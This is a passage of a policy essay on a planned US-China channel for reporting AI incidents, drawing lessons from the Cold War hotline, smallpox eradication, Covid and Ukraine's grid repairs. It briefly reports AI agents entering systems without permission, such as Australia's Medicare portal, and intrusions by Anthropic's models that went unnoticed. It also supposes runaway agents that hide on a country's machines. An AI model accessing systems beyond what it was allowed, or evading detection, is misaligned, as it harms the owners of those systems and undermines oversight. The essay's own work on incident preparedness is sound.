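An official who discovers an American AI agent inside a Chinese hospital's computers needs to know whether this is serious enough to report, whom to call and what to disclose, and the Chinese official who answers needs to know what to do next. Public statements about the U.S.-China channel for AI incidents do not answer these questions. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House gave no starting date and did not explain which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. They may have settled some of these questions in private.

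The threshold for sending a warning matters a lot. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests a likely trigger would be an agent entering websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an OpenAI agent entered a Chinese government portal the way one entered Australia's Medicare portal, Triolo's trigger would require a warning but Chan's probably would not. A low threshold would reveal problems early but might produce so many messages that officials stopped reading them carefully, while a high threshold might mean the first message arrived after people had died.

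Triolo adds that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. A government cannot use the channel to warn others about an incident it doesn't know about. Even Australia, an ally, heard about the Medicare intrusion only months later.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most the current relationship allows. China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes both sides reluctant to give anything away. He still thinks talking could help each government understand the risks.

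### When rivals have cooperated

Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), is more hopeful. In GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), he argues that no responsible country wants to unleash a catastrophe and that a shared instinct for self-preservation may be enough to bring rivals together. He cites past cooperation on the ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation. But shared danger has sometimes led to hoarding instead, so it helps to look at how else those cases differed.

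During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following June, the US and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct line. The agreement specified the cable's route, a backup radio link, the number of teleprinters and the method of encryption. The line opened ten weeks later, and operators on each side sent regular test messages.

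The hotline proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, the United States sent aircraft towards the ship. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier that the aircraft were only going to investigate, so that nearby Soviet forces would not mistake them for an attack. A government would need to give a very similar warning before a disruptive response to an AI incident.

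The hotline worked because each government wanted the other to understand what it was doing, and could send a message without opening its military bases to inspectors or giving up weapons. The same would largely be true of warnings about AI, but less so of evidence, which is much more sensitive. Johnson also knew where his own aircraft were going, whereas a government dealing with runaway agents might not know what the agents would do next.

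The other side also has to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China declined the US defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China had also cancelled several military talks the previous August to protest against US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. A government that breaks off contact to show its anger is most likely to do so when contact is most needed. That could easily happen again. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), new American chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal threaten the present détente.

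To eradicate smallpox, the United States and the Soviet Union had to contribute resources as well as exchange messages. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. An American, Donald Henderson, led the World Health Organization's intensified programme from 1967, and the United States supplied money and specialists. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

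The United States and the Soviet Union both had good reasons to cooperate against smallpox. The virus could return to any country from abroad, so each gained from ending it elsewhere. It had no animal hosts, its rash was easy to recognise, and a freeze-dried vaccine survived transport in hot countries. Neither superpower had to reveal military secrets, and neither blamed the other for creating the disease. However, cooperation did not stop the Soviet Union from secretly developing smallpox as a weapon during the same decades.

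Only some of these conditions would hold for AI. Countries would gain from clearing runaway agents out of one another's computers, and a software fix is even easier to share than a vaccine. But there would be a developer to blame, and the agents might hide or run on the same machines as a country's most valuable AI. Rival states would probably cooperate most easily after an incident that clearly threatened both and was hard to blame on either.

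### What Covid showed about secrecy and supplies

In January 2020, the Chinese government delayed publishing the genome of the new coronavirus, which several Chinese laboratories had already decoded. The virologist Zhang Yongzhen's team published it without permission on 11 January, and the authorities closed his laboratory the next day for "rectification". Within two days of publication, the American company Moderna and its government partners had settled on a vaccine design. Sharing the genome was very useful, but a scientist had to take a personal risk to do it. A year later, Chinese officials refused to give a World Health Organization team raw data on early cases, according to a member of the team.

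Even allies had disputes over supplies. By April 2020, 80 countries and customs territories had restricted exports, mostly of medical goods, according to the World Trade Organization. Germany and France limited exports of masks while Italy urgently needed them, and the United States pressed the manufacturer 3M to stop sending respirators to Canada. In spring 2021, India largely stopped exporting vaccines as its own cases surged.

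Two problems made cooperation harder on Covid than on smallpox. Sharing information early could expose officials' mistakes, and every country needed the same scarce goods at once. An AI incident would very likely cause the first problem. It would cause the second only if it damaged equipment in many countries at once, as an attack on a widely used control system might. Countries could then be competing for replacements within days.

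### Repairing a grid under attack

Recovery can begin long before an attacker stops, as it did in Ukraine. Russia has repeatedly bombed the country's power system with missiles and drones since October 2022. On 23 November 2022, an attack disconnected all of Ukraine's nuclear plants from the grid and blacked out much of the country. Engineers reconnected the plants within about two days. They have since repaired many of the same substations several times, though some attacks have killed repair crews.

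Ukraine had some advantages. Its Soviet-era grid had served much more heavy industry than the country has today, so it had spare capacity. Demand fell further when millions of people fled. Utilities had old equipment in storage and experienced staff who knew how to work around damage. They also built concrete shelters around important transformers.

Much of the rest came from abroad. Less than three weeks after the full-scale invasion began, Ukraine connected its grid to continental Europe's, which later let it import roughly a tenth of its winter peak demand. Donors put more than €1 billion into a fund for energy equipment. Lithuania gave large transformers and, through an EU-coordinated operation, the equipment of an entire power plant. Western air defences protected some of what engineers had repaired, but Ukraine never had enough interceptors to protect everything.

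This help had limits, though nobody can say exactly how much would have worked without it. Between March and May 2024, Ukraine lost about nine gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly half of its peak demand the previous winter. Engineers can replace a substation's damaged parts much faster than they can rebuild a power station. In January 2026, Kyiv's mayor said that one attack had left about half of the city's apartment buildings without heating.

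In a hypothetical example, a country starts the winter with 100 large transformers. Attackers destroy ten a month, or five if air defence is strong. Foreign aid raises the number the country can replace each month from three to eight. Its stock shrinks unless it has both foreign aid and strong air defence.

| Situation | Destroyed each month | Replacements available each month | Working after six months |
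|---|---|---|---|
| Aid and strong air defence | 5 | 8 | 100 |
| Aid, weak air defence | 10 | 8 | 88 |
| No aid, strong air defence | 5 | 3 | 88 |
| No aid, weak air defence | 10 | 3 | 58 |

Losing either form of help leaves the country with 12 fewer transformers. Losing both leaves it with 42 fewer, because attackers destroy more transformers while the country can replace fewer.

If the likely donors were also at war, both kinds of help could disappear together. Governments would keep interceptors and transformers for themselves, and the factories and ports that had supplied Ukraine might be under attack. A war over Taiwan would also interrupt the supply of computers, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. Neutral countries might still help, but they would probably have many requests and far less to give. Ukraine's experience is therefore good evidence that a country can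 keep recovering during a war when richer countries at peace support it, but much weaker evidence about recovery during a war between the great powers.

After an AI attack, restored systems would need protection from the attacker, just as Ukraine's repaired power grid needs air defence. Ukrainian engineers can see when a missile has destroyed a transformer, but a compromised control system may appear to be working normally. The attacker might also get back in through a repair crew's laptop.

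### Preparations that need little trust

The rule adopted after the Chernobyl nuclear disaster may be the most useful model for a notification rule. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the accident of 26 April 1986 until instruments in Sweden detected the radiation two days later. By September, governments had agreed on a convention that requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could significantly affect them, and to report its time, location and nature. The convention does not require countries to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

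An AI rule could also leave out military systems at first and define reportable incidents narrowly. The warning would need to identify the affected systems and explain how to recognise the agents, but it would not have to include the model itself or its training data. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful in tense times if the two sides protected sensitive information well enough. Countries would have more reason to report honestly if others were likely to find out anyway, as Sweden did. Such detection is less certain with software, because none of the organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed its models' intrusions.

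Technical contacts cost very little. A few specialists in each country could exchange phone numbers, test the line every day and practise with invented incidents. They would need a connection that worked without the internet and a way to check that messages were genuine, since AI can imitate a colleague's voice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council complains that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. Specialists could write some together without revealing anything about their real systems.

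The danger is that governments let such contacts lapse. Reuters reported in 2020 that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had cut its staff in China from about 47 to 14 in the years before the pandemic. More staff might not have overcome Chinese secrecy, but the cuts left the United States with fewer people there whom it could ask for information.

Countries can stockpile spare equipment without a rival's agreement, but the rules for releasing it have to cover the emergency at hand. Many American electricity companies belong to a scheme that requires members to sell spare transformers to a member that has lost its own. The requirement applies only after a terrorist attack for which the president has declared an emergency. An accident caused by an AI agent might not count as terrorism, and investigators might not know for weeks whether it was an accident. A rule based on the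 damage, whatever its cause, would avoid that delay. Stockpiles also have to include transformers that fit the sites most likely to need them.

Gruetzemacher considers resilience at home more politically achievable than slowing AI development, and much of it does not depend on a rival's cooperation. A hospital that can run on paper records for a week can keep treating patients even if China does not respond to calls. A country that fixes its software quickly is also less exposed to agents still running abroad.

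But national resilience can't remove those agents, and some resilience measures might worry a rival. A country that can keep running with its networks disconnected has less to fear from a cyberwar, so others may wonder whether it is preparing to start one. Food stocks and paper records are less threatening than a plan to cut a whole country off from the internet, and announcing a disconnection exercise in advance would also reduce suspicion. The United States and Russia have long notified each other before test-launching long-range missiles for much the same reason.
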